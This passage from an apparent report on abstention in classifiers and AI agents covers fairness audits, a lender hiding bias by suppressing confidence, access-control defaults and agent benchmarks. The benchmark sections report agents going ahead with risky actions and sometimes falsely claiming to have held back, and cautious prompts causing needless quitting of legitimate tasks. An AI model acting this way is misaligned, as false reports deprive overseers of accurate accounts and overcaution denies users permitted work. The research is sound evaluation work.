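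The choice of confidence score also affects which cases a classifier declines. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) compared the top class's lead over the runner-up with the top class's raw score, using three image models and aiming for 80% coverage. On photographs of birds, the lead depended partly on whether the background suited the bird. Coverage for the worst-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points below average with the lead, but only 4 to 6 points below with the raw score. Using the raw score increased the overall error rate on accepted images by about 2 points.

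On photographs of everyday objects in different settings, the raw score narrowed the coverage gap for only two of the three models, and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points for all three. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the raw score with adding random noise to the lead. With enough noise, a model declines cases at random, so every group has the same coverage but abstention is useless. A proposed repair should therefore produce fewer errors than noise that equalizes coverage to the same degree. For one model, the raw score failed this test on the everyday objects.

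#### When a difference is real, and when it is unfair

A difference in abstention rates between groups may be due to chance. If a system declines to decide 20% of all claims, it will decline for at least 3 people in about a third of groups of 10, even if it treats everyone alike. A rate of 300 out of 1,000 would be strong evidence of a difference. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses different statistical tests for large and small groups and identifies groups too small to support any conclusion. An auditor should report these groups as unresolved, not as fair.

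A real difference in abstention rates between groups may also be justified. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that track students' learning. Their abstention rate was 19–22% for every gender, but it was higher in school years 9 to 11 (22–29%) than in years 5 to 8 (15–18%). The paper does not classify this as unfair, because it found that the models did not abstain on any group more than the difficulty of its cases warranted. That defense is weaker if the difficulty comes from poor data. A classifier trained on few seasonal workers' claims will have difficulty with them, but the agency could collect more examples.

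Auditors also need outcomes for both accepted and rejected people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who learn the true outcome only for the people they accept, as when a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Groups that look alike among accepted people can still differ in the whole population.

### Declining people on purpose

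An institution can also abuse abstention. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that does not want certain customers. Because a regulator might notice if it rejected them openly, the lender reports that its model is uncertain about them and sends them through a slow review with extra requirements, until many give up.

Researchers have shown that a model's owner can lower its confidence for a chosen group while leaving its answers almost unchanged. A lender that does this still knows who is likely to repay, and an audit of accuracy finds nothing wrong. But the model is no longer calibrated for that group, because it is right much more often than its confidence implies. If its confidence is about 0.60 for each of 200 people, it should be right about roughly 120 of them, so 188 right answers would be suspicious.

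The proposed audit looks for this discrepancy without revealing the model to the auditor:

1. The institution commits to a model by a cryptographic method that prevents it from changing the model later.
2. It runs the model on reference cases with known outcomes and proves that each score came from the committed model.
3. The protocol sorts the cases into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band.
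4. The auditor learns only whether the difference stays within an agreed tolerance in every band.

The institution backs these steps with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the auditor verify the result without learning anything else about the model. The institution must also tie its live decisions to the same commitment. Otherwise, it could pass the audit with one model and use another on customers.

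The table gives results for four datasets after the researchers lowered a model's confidence for one group or category:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error in the affected band | Proof time per reference case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 91.7% | 91.8% | 11 points | 0.4 seconds |
| Income | 85.0% | 84.9% | 9 points | 0.7 seconds |
| Age from a photograph | 56.9% | 57.0% | 33 points | 333 seconds |
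| CIFAR-100 images | 84.0% | 83.9% | 58 points | Under 333 seconds |

The manipulation showed clearly in the calibration errors, though not in the accuracy figures. The proof is practical for small models that process tables of data, but for the age model, checking all 4,741 reference photographs at this speed would take about 18 days.

#### Who chooses the reference data

The audit can detect suppressed confidence only if the reference data include enough of the people affected. In the loan test, these were people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. They made up about 2% of the data, so the full reference set of 9,000 cases would contain about 194 of them, but a random sample of 500 would contain about 11. When the researchers removed such people from the reference data, the suppression became much harder to detect.

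An institution that supplies the reference data can leave these people out. It can't tamper with the selection if the auditor supplies the data instead, but the auditor then has to find suitable cases with known outcomes, which can be expensive. When the institution may be acting in bad faith, only the auditor's own data provide a convincing check.

Even with good reference data, an auditor can miss the problem by checking only whole bands. Suppose 100 targeted people share the 0.60 band with 900 others. If the model is right about 94% of the targeted people and 60% of the rest, its accuracy in the band is 63.4%, only 3.4 points above its confidence. An auditor who suspects that a group is a target should therefore check that group separately.

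As Rabanser and colleagues point out, a failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be poorly calibrated for innocent reasons. A lender acting in bad faith could still pass by no longer collecting the information that would settle some applicants' cases. The model's uncertainty about those applicants would then be real, and its calibration would be fine. To catch this, the auditor has to ask why the information is missing.

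### What the records can show

For a rule-based system, the auditor can see exactly which information is missing. Suppose a dismissed worker has worked enough weeks but the file has no finding about misconduct. The record of the system's reasoning could look like this:

| Rule | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|
| Eligible if there was no misconduct and the worker has enough weeks | The file does not establish that there was no misconduct |
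| Ineligible if there was misconduct | The file does not establish misconduct |
| Ineligible if the worker has too few weeks | The file shows enough weeks |

The auditor can check this explanation by adding the missing finding, as in the deletion test in the previous section.

Chandrasekaran (2026) proposes in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* that each record of a classifier's decision identify the input, the model version and the version of the policy that routed the case, and give the probabilities, the threshold and the final decision. An auditor can then replay the decision and see whether a different threshold would have changed it. But the record for the dismissed worker would show that 0.72 is below 0.80 and would contain nothing about misconduct.

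Chandrasekaran's model learns "to be determined" from examples as a third answer. This may help it recognize incomplete cases, but a high probability of "to be determined" doesn't identify the missing fact. An auditor could change one field at a time to see what raises a classifier's score, but what the model responds to may differ from what the law requires.

The rule-based explanation has limits too, because it can be accurate about what the program lacked even when the abstention is a mistake. A clerk may have filed the employer's statement under the wrong name, so the agency has the missing fact but the program doesn't. Or a programmer may have required a statement from the employer when the law also accepts one from the worker. To find such mistakes, the auditor has to compare the program's facts with the original documents and its rules with the law.

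Rules can also burden one group more than another. If resorts often close for the season before answering the agency's letters, a rule that requires the employer's statement will leave many seasonal workers' claims undecided. An institution could write such a rule on purpose. The rule's wording is easier to inspect than a manipulated score, but its effect becomes clear only when someone counts the undecided claims in each group and checks how they ended.

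### Testing for sufficient evidence in job interviews

Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tried to give a language model some of the structure of a rule-based system. The model assessed written answers to interview questions against three criteria each, and labeled the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. Fixed rules then produced the recommendation:

- Advance the candidate if the evidence on all three criteria is positive.
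- Do not advance the candidate if the evidence on any criterion is negative.
- Defer in every other case.

Software also checked that the passages the model quoted as evidence appeared in the answer. Finally, a stability check compared three wordings of the same answer. If another model judged the wordings equivalent, all three had to lead to the same definite recommendation. Otherwise, the system deferred all three.

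The final test used 216 synthetic answers:

| Method | Coverage | Disagreement with the reference when it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 71.3% | 1.95% |
| Evidence labels | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Evidence labels and quotation check | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| All checks | 85.2% | 3.8% |

The study shows that explicit rules can make a language model's abstentions traceable to a criterion or a failed check. However, the stability check deferred 11 more answers, 10 of which had agreed with the reference. In each of those 10 cases, two wordings had led to "advance", but the check deferred the answer because the third had led to "defer". The check had looked more useful in an earlier round, where 11 of the 26 answers it deferred had disagreed with the reference.

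The study does not show that the system recognizes insufficient evidence. Of the 216 answers, 72 were written to lack necessary information, but the full system still made a recommendation on 51 of them. Only five of those 51 recommendations were mistakes according to the reference, because it marked just 22 answers in the whole test for deferral. Either many of the answers contained more evidence than intended, or the reference was too lenient.

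The same family of models wrote the answers and produced most of the reference labels, so the answers and labels may contain the same errors. The quotation check shows only that a passage exists, not that it supports the conclusion. No real applicants took part, and Alsayed did not test fairness between groups or what would happen to a deferred candidate.

### Legal duties

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that an abstention threshold can be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010 even if it is the same for everyone. A claimant would have to show that the threshold puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. Being sent more often to a slower, less consistent process could be enough. The organization would then have to show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve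 a legitimate aim. Public authorities must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

Sargeant and colleagues consider direct discrimination unlikely, because uncertainty is not a close enough proxy for a protected characteristic. A lender that deliberately lowered its model's confidence for one ethnic group would have a much weaker defense, since it would be treating people less favorably because of their ethnicity.

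Proportionality depends partly on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The paper mentions recalibration, separate thresholds for different groups, and showing the human the uncertain prediction with a warning. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibrating all the scores together rarely changes their order. Recalibrating each group separately, however, could change whose cases the system declines to decide. Separate thresholds would need careful legal advice, because they treat people differently based on the protected characteristic itself.

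Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds, because it keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the prediction. They accept that it may not improve decisions. In one study they cite, most loan officers who overrode a model did no better than chance or favored groups that already had an advantage. A warning also works less well than abstention when a decisive fact is missing, because the caseworker may still give weight to the score.

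The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and allow effective human oversight. As Alsayed notes, the Act does not specify how much evidence a recommendation needs. The logging and oversight duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so an employer has to check the amended timetable to know whether they apply yet.

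The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The UK relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept safeguards such as the right to human intervention. When software declines to decide a claim, referring it to a caseworker can mean the decision is no longer solely automated, if the caseworker really decides it. If an agency's software leaves "undecided" claims unpaid, a claimant could argue that the software has made the decision.

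## Turning a withheld conclusion into a withheld action

A system that abstains on a benefit claim needs one fallback action. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a booking site or a payment service. It may need many fallback actions in a single task, because reaching no conclusion does not determine whether it should pay, refuse, wait or ask.

### Defaults in access control

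Access-control systems, which decide whether someone may open a file or connect to a server, have long needed an explicit answer. In XACML 3.0, a standard from OASIS, one component evaluates the rules and another grants or refuses access. The evaluation has four possible results:

- Permit
- Deny
- NotApplicable, if no rule covers the request
- Indeterminate, if the evaluation fails, for example because a fact is missing

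A deny-biased component grants access only on "Permit", while a permit-biased one refuses access only on "Deny". Either may consult another evaluator or resubmit the request before acting. For a base component, the standard leaves the behavior on the other two results undefined, so its developer has to choose what it does. A newer OASIS draft keeps the four results.

By default, XACML treats a missing fact as an empty set of values, so the gap might never lead to "Indeterminate". A rule that bars suspended employees then doesn't apply to someone whose status is missing, and another rule may let that person in.

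Cedar, a policy language from AWS, returns only "allow" or "deny". According to Cedar's documentation, it denies every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. It also skips any rule that produces an error. According to comments in Cedar's source code, the developers debated other ways to handle errors, but skipping is the only one available.

Skipping a prohibition that produces an error can defeat its purpose. In an example from One Cloud Please, a developer's blog, one rule permits all connections and another forbids connections to an administrators' address unless the field "viaAdminNetwork" is true. For connections from outside the administrators' network, the software omits the field instead of setting it to false. The prohibition then produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the first rule allows the connection.

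The same missing field would be harmless if the designer had written a permission for the administrators' address instead of a prohibition. Cedar would skip the faulty permission and deny the call, because nothing else allowed it.

| Where the fact is missing | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| XACML, fact marked as required | Usually Indeterminate | Depends on the component's bias |
| Cedar, in a rule that permits | Rule skipped | Denied, unless another rule permits it |
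| Cedar, in a rule that forbids | Rule skipped | Allowed, if another rule permits it |

Cedar lets developers check their rules against a schema, which describes the fields that requests contain. Its response to a request also lists any rules that produced errors, so the calling software can refuse that request. These details now matter for agents because developers can apply such rules to an agent's tool calls and their parameters, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes.

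### When doing nothing does harm

Denying access is a sensible default for a server room, where someone turned away by mistake can ask again. But an electronically locked fire exit should open if its controller cannot reach a decision.

As in medical screening, the threshold for acting depends on the harm each kind of error would do. If *A* is the harm of acting when action is not needed and *B* is the harm of failing to act when it is, acting is better when the probability that action is needed exceeds *A* / (*A* + *B*).

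If a wrong bank transfer is 19 times as bad as a delayed one, the agent should be at least 95% sure the transfer is right before sending it. If trapping someone behind a fire exit is 999 times as bad as opening it needlessly, a 0.1% chance that someone needs to get out is enough to justify opening it. A rule-based system that returns "unknown" gives no probability, so the designer has to choose the default action by comparing the two harms directly.

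The harm of not acting often grows with time. A dismissed worker may manage for a week without benefits but not for two months. The agency could make a provisional payment while it looks for the missing misconduct finding. Such a payment is easier to reverse than an eviction, although recovering the money could cause hardship.

### Choosing a fallback

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, distinguish three reasons for an agent to hold back its next action. An input may be missing, the agent may be unable to confirm the state of the system, or nobody may have approved the action. They match these reasons with asking, checking and handing over. A designer also needs a plan for cases where none of these works, or where the agent has already changed something. The options are easiest to consider in this order:

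1. Ask, if the user can supply the missing fact or approval. "Which Sarah should get the bonus, and for what reason?" is easier to answer than "I need more information."
2. Check once more, if a query that changes nothing could settle the matter. The designer should limit the number of attempts in advance, so that the agent doesn't repeat a failing query indefinitely.
3. Hand over to a person, if the decision requires authority or judgment that the user and the agent lack. The message should state what the agent has done, which condition is unmet and what the person has to decide.
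4. Stop, if nobody can respond in time and waiting does less harm than acting. The agent should tell the user what remains undone.
5. Undo earlier steps, if leaving the task half-finished would do harm. Undoing is itself an action, so it needs the same checks as any other.

A system that asks a question or hands over a decision needs a time limit and a rule for what to do if nobody replies, because without them, no reply means the system refuses indefinitely.

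The action to take after an abstention depends on the reason for it, so the agent has to report that reason. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two specialized models in an assistant for online merchants to do so. When a model cannot handle a request, it reports to the coordinating model whether the request is ambiguous, lacks an input, needs an unsupported function or belongs with another specialist. The coordinator can then send the merchant a question, route the request elsewhere or try something else. The share of responses that passed the researchers' checks rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. A language model did part of the checking, and its verdicts matched experts' verdicts 88.3% of the time.

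### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose that each step of a task has a 1% chance of being wrong without anyone catching it, and that the steps fail independently. The chance of at least one uncaught error in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

| Uncaught errors per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

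A check that catches four out of five errors moves a task from the first row to the second. But false alarms add up in the same way. If the check needlessly stops 2% of steps, it will interrupt 64% of 50-step tasks at least once.

The steps in a real task are not independent. If errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, fewer tasks will contain an error, but those that do may go badly wrong because an unverified assumption early on can affect every later step.

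Checks matter most before steps that are hard to reverse. Suppose a traveler asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and then finds no window seat, the traveler has no flight, and reporting the problem doesn't restore the old booking. The agent should find the seat, get approval for any extra cost and reserve the seat before canceling. If one of those steps fails, the traveler still has the original flight.

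### AgentAbstain

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed agents making this mistake with flights. Their test contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes it right to do one and wrong to do the other. As in other paired tests, an agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

The environments contain 541 tools, of which 176 change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. In 131 pairs, the task calls for such a change, and software checks the log for whether the agent made it. A language model separately judges whether the agent's final reply declines the task or asks for clarification. To pass the task that it should decline, the agent has to withhold the change and either decline or ask for clarification in its reply. The other 132 pairs ask only for information,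 so the reply alone determines the result. In a check of 80 replies, the judge disagreed with the majority of human annotators on two.

In the first five of the eight scenarios, the agent can detect the problem from the request or the list of tools. In the last three, it can find the problem only by using the tools. The last column shows the average result for the 17 models.

| Scenario | Why the agent should hold back | Pairs right |
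|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The request omits a necessary detail | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | The request has several possible meanings | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
| High stakes | The action is drastic and may be a mistake | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | A required tool is not available | 67% |
| Tool failure | A required tool returns errors | 56% |
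| Conflicting evidence | Two records disagree | 28% |
| Emergent risk | A file turns out to be confidential, for example | 55% |

On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, 59.5%, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.7, at 59.4%, was too small to be meaningful. Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and 65.4% of those it should have declined, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus.

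The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something. They correctly declined 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of requests for information only.

Some of the expected abstentions are debatable. In one task, location records place a person at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. According to the paper, the agent should decline because this is implausible for a pedestrian, but the implied speed is 42 km/h, which is ordinary for a car. Three annotators judged 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed, so such cases are probably uncommon. The study has no human scores for comparison. Each model attempted each task only once in the main test, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

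#### How the agents failed

Liu and colleagues sorted the attempts at tasks that agents should have declined into four outcomes:

| What the agent did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Held back and told the user | 59.9% |
| Held back without telling the user | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The silent cases do no immediate harm, but the user may assume the task is finished. The last outcome is rare but especially dangerous because the user has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of its attempts at tasks that involved a change.

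A harmless result can also be luck. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 from an account that held $4,825.33, and only the low balance stopped them. A test that checked only the final balance would have counted these failed attempts as restraint.

In the three scenarios where the problem appears only during the task, the agents failed in 37.4% of attempts. In 74% of those failures, a tool had already returned evidence of the problem, but the agent went ahead. In another 23%, the evidence never came up, and in the remaining 3%, the agent acted before it could have seen the evidence. Giving agents more information would therefore fix only a minority of these failures. For the rest, the designer needs a mechanism that blocks the next action once the evidence has appeared.

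#### Whether newer models do better

Developers have since released newer models, so the failure patterns are more informative than the scores. Progress within model families was uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly declined tasks at a rate 22 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model. But the rate was 9 points lower for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5, and 9 points lower for DeepSeek V4 Pro than for DeepSeek V3.2, although both newer models were better at the tasks they should carry out.

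Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which compares 15 agents on two benchmarks, reports that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. It covers consistency, predictability, robustness and safety, but not abstention directly. A company that switches to a newer model should therefore repeat its own abstention tests.

### Stopping in time

An agent may waste many steps before it stops. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang measured this delay in 13 systems on more than 28,000 shopping, computer-terminal and question-answering tasks, some of which were impossible. On impossible shopping tasks, the strongest system eventually stopped in 83.2% of cases but stopped promptly in only 26.7%. Larger models improved mainly at stopping eventually rather than promptly.

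Luo and colleagues then had a model analyze 20 past attempts and write a short set of rules for recognizing an impossible task. Adding the rules to the agent's instructions raised the rate at which it stopped promptly from 26.7% to 57.4%, and the rate at which it eventually stopped to 100%. These figures cover only impossible tasks, so anyone who uses such rules should also count how many possible tasks the agent gives up on.

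### Telling an agent that it may quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler remedy on 12 models using ToolEmu, a set of 144 risky scenarios in which a language model simulates the tools. One prompt did not mention quitting, another permitted it, and a third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu wrote the third prompt, so its wording was not fitted to the test.

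Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The third prompt raised safety by 0.39 points on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but its effect varied widely:

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
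| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

Merely permitting agents to quit had less effect on most models. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a strong bias toward completing a task, but that explicit instructions can overcome this bias.

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks and remained about as helpful, which the researchers explain by saying that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible for ToolEmu, whose instructions deliberately omit important details and whose simulator is designed to provoke failures. Ordinary work contains many more tasks that an agent should finish, so needless quitting would reduce helpfulness more there.

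AgentAbstain includes such tasks, and it shows that cost. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if any check failed:

| Model | Tasks to be done, passed | Tasks to be declined, passed | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% → 85% | 44% → 75% | 40% → 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% → 88% | 43% → 67% | 37% → 58% |
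| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% → 56% | 79% → 93% | 59% → 51% |

The instruction helped the two models that had acted too readily but made the cautious one worse overall. Gemini 3 Flash's 62.9% and the 64.1% that Claude Opus 4.7 reached with different software around it are both higher than the best score in the main test, so an agent's score also depends on its instructions and surrounding software. But the researchers wrote the strict instruction knowing the eight scenarios, so it may work less well on problems that nobody anticipated.

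### Checking conditions outside the model

A prompt still leaves the decision to the model. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose "informed abstention", in which a separate program blocks an action until its conditions are met. The program sits between the agent and its tools and makes three checks:

1. Before the call, it verifies that every required field has a value. Given "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", it finds two employees named Sarah and no reason for the bonus, so it blocks the payment and names both gaps.
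2. Also before the call, a second language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user has explicitly approved the action.
3. After the call, it queries the system up to five times to confirm the result, for example by checking that the payment ledger has a new entry.

This resembles a rule-based gate around a learned agent. The action requires positive evidence that its conditions hold, as with the stricter rule for the school bus at the railway crossing. But only the required-field check is purely a rule, because approval depends on a language model's reading of the conversation. The check on the result comes too late to prevent a wrong payment, but it can stop the agent from reporting success or building on a failed step.

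Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the program with seven models on 144 scenarios from staff management and server administration. In 120 of them the agent should hold back, and in 24 the user has supplied everything necessary. The table gives the share of hazardous scenarios blocked, followed by the share of safe ones completed:

| Model | No policy | Cautious prompt | Prompt and program |
|---|---|---|---|
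| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Across all seven models, the program blocked 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous scenarios and let agents complete 75% to 92% of the safe ones. With the prompt alone, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe scenarios, because it held back even after the user had approved the action.

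The recovery cannot be attributed to the program alone, because the prompt in that condition also told agents to proceed without asking again if the user had already approved the action. Testing this longer prompt without the program would show how much the program contributes. The version with no policy was not a neutral baseline, because its prompt told the agent not to delay.

The completion rates are also imprecise. Completing 22 of 24 safe scenarios is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 98%. Even that range is too narrow, because all 144 scenarios are versions of 24 originals, and the safe ones probably come from only four. The blocking rate may also understate how often agents avoided the hazardous action. The paper attributes the shortfall in blocking to agents that stopped before calling a tool, which the program cannot detect.

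The second model is a possible weak point. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend giving it only the user's latest message, so that misleading text elsewhere cannot affect its output. The version they tested receives the entire conversation, though not the agent's private reasoning, so a false claim of approval earlier in the conversation could still cause an error.

Someone also has to write the conditions for every tool, which is manageable for the handful in the test but much harder for a company with hundreds. If a condition is missing, the gate lets the action through, which is the same problem as a missing exception in any rule base.

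### The people who receive the cases

Handing a case over works only if someone has time for it. Suppose that the benefits agency receives 1,000 claims a week and has four caseworkers, who can each review 60. They can handle 240 referrals, so 200 a week is no problem. In the earlier example of a run of difficult claims, keeping the classifier's error rate at 5% raised the number of referrals to 520. The backlog then grows by 280 claims a week:

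| Weeks of difficult claims | Claims waiting | Wait for a new referral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 1.2 weeks |
| 4 | 1,120 | 4.7 weeks |
| 10 | 2,800 | 11.7 weeks |

If referrals return to 200 after four weeks, the caseworkers can clear only 40 old claims a week, so the backlog lasts another 28 weeks.

Even if they halved the time they spend on each claim, they would review only 480 a week. If working faster raised their error rate from 5% to 15%, they would make 72 errors a week, three times as many as the classifier makes on the 480 claims it accepts. The agency would have kept its promise about the classifier's error rate, but its decisions would be worse overall.

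A fixed penalty per referral, as in Chow's rule, leaves out this effect. A referral takes half an hour of someone's time, and when the queue is full, it also delays other claimants. The agency should decide in advance what to do when the queue reaches a certain length. It could bring in more staff, make provisional payments or accept a higher error rate on claims where a mistake is easy to correct. It should also review claims in order of the harm that waiting would do, so that a claimant about to lose a home is seen before one with savings.

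Even with enough time, reviewers may decide a case differently because they know a machine referred it. A caseworker could take "the system is uncertain" as a reason to doubt the claimant, although it describes the classifier. Pesenti and colleagues found with their galaxy images that the mix of cases can also affect accuracy. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on how automation can weaken the skills and attention people need when it fails. If the classifier handles all the routine claims, new caseworkers may never learn what a normal claim looks like.

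An agency can test the wording of its referrals on old claims with known outcomes. It would assign each claim at random to one of three versions:

- the file alone
- the file with a note that the system abstained
- the file with a note naming the missing fact

Comparing error rates and review times would show whether the note helps. The agency should count wrong approvals and wrong denials separately, since a note that makes caseworkers more suspicious could reduce the first while increasing the second.

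### Learning to ask less often

An agent can learn from the answers people give it and ask fewer questions over time. But if a single mistake could be irreversible, even a very low error rate may be too high. With a 0.01% chance of disaster at each step, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 steps is about 63%.

The total risk can stay small indefinitely only if the risk per step keeps falling fast enough. If *eₜ* is the chance of disaster at step *t*, the chance of ever having one is at most

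e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …

Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 0.001% per step and halves every 1,000 steps. The risks then add up to at most 2%, however long the agent runs. If the risk instead stays at 0.001% per step, disaster eventually becomes almost certain. An agent therefore cannot simply ask for help during a trial period and then carry on with whatever error rate remains.

A cautious agent can ask a person about any case unlike those the person has already decided, and otherwise copy the person's decision on a similar case. Suppose the agent handles payments of up to $10,000 and treats two payments as alike if they differ by no more than $100. It needs to ask at most about 100 questions, because after that every possible payment is within $100 of one it has asked about. As with the learner that must say "I don't know" instead of making a mistake, the limit does not depend on how many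 cases arrive.

The limit on the number of questions rises steeply with the number of features. With two features that each need 100 divisions, the agent may have to ask 10,000 questions. With ten such features, the limit is 10²⁰, which is too high to be useful in practice, so the agent needs some further knowledge of which features matter.

The strategy also depends on several assumptions:

- Similar cases require the same decision. This fails if payments above $5,000 need a manager's approval, because $4,950 and $5,040 differ by less than $100.
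- The person gives the right answer. If not, the agent copies the mistake to every similar case.
- The answer arrives before the agent has to act, and waiting does no serious harm.
- The correct decisions do not change.

A written rule can help with the first problem. If the program includes the approval limit, the agent can treat payments on either side of it as different, however close the amounts are. When the limit changes, the agency should update the rule and discard past answers about payments between the old and new limits, so that the agent asks about them again.
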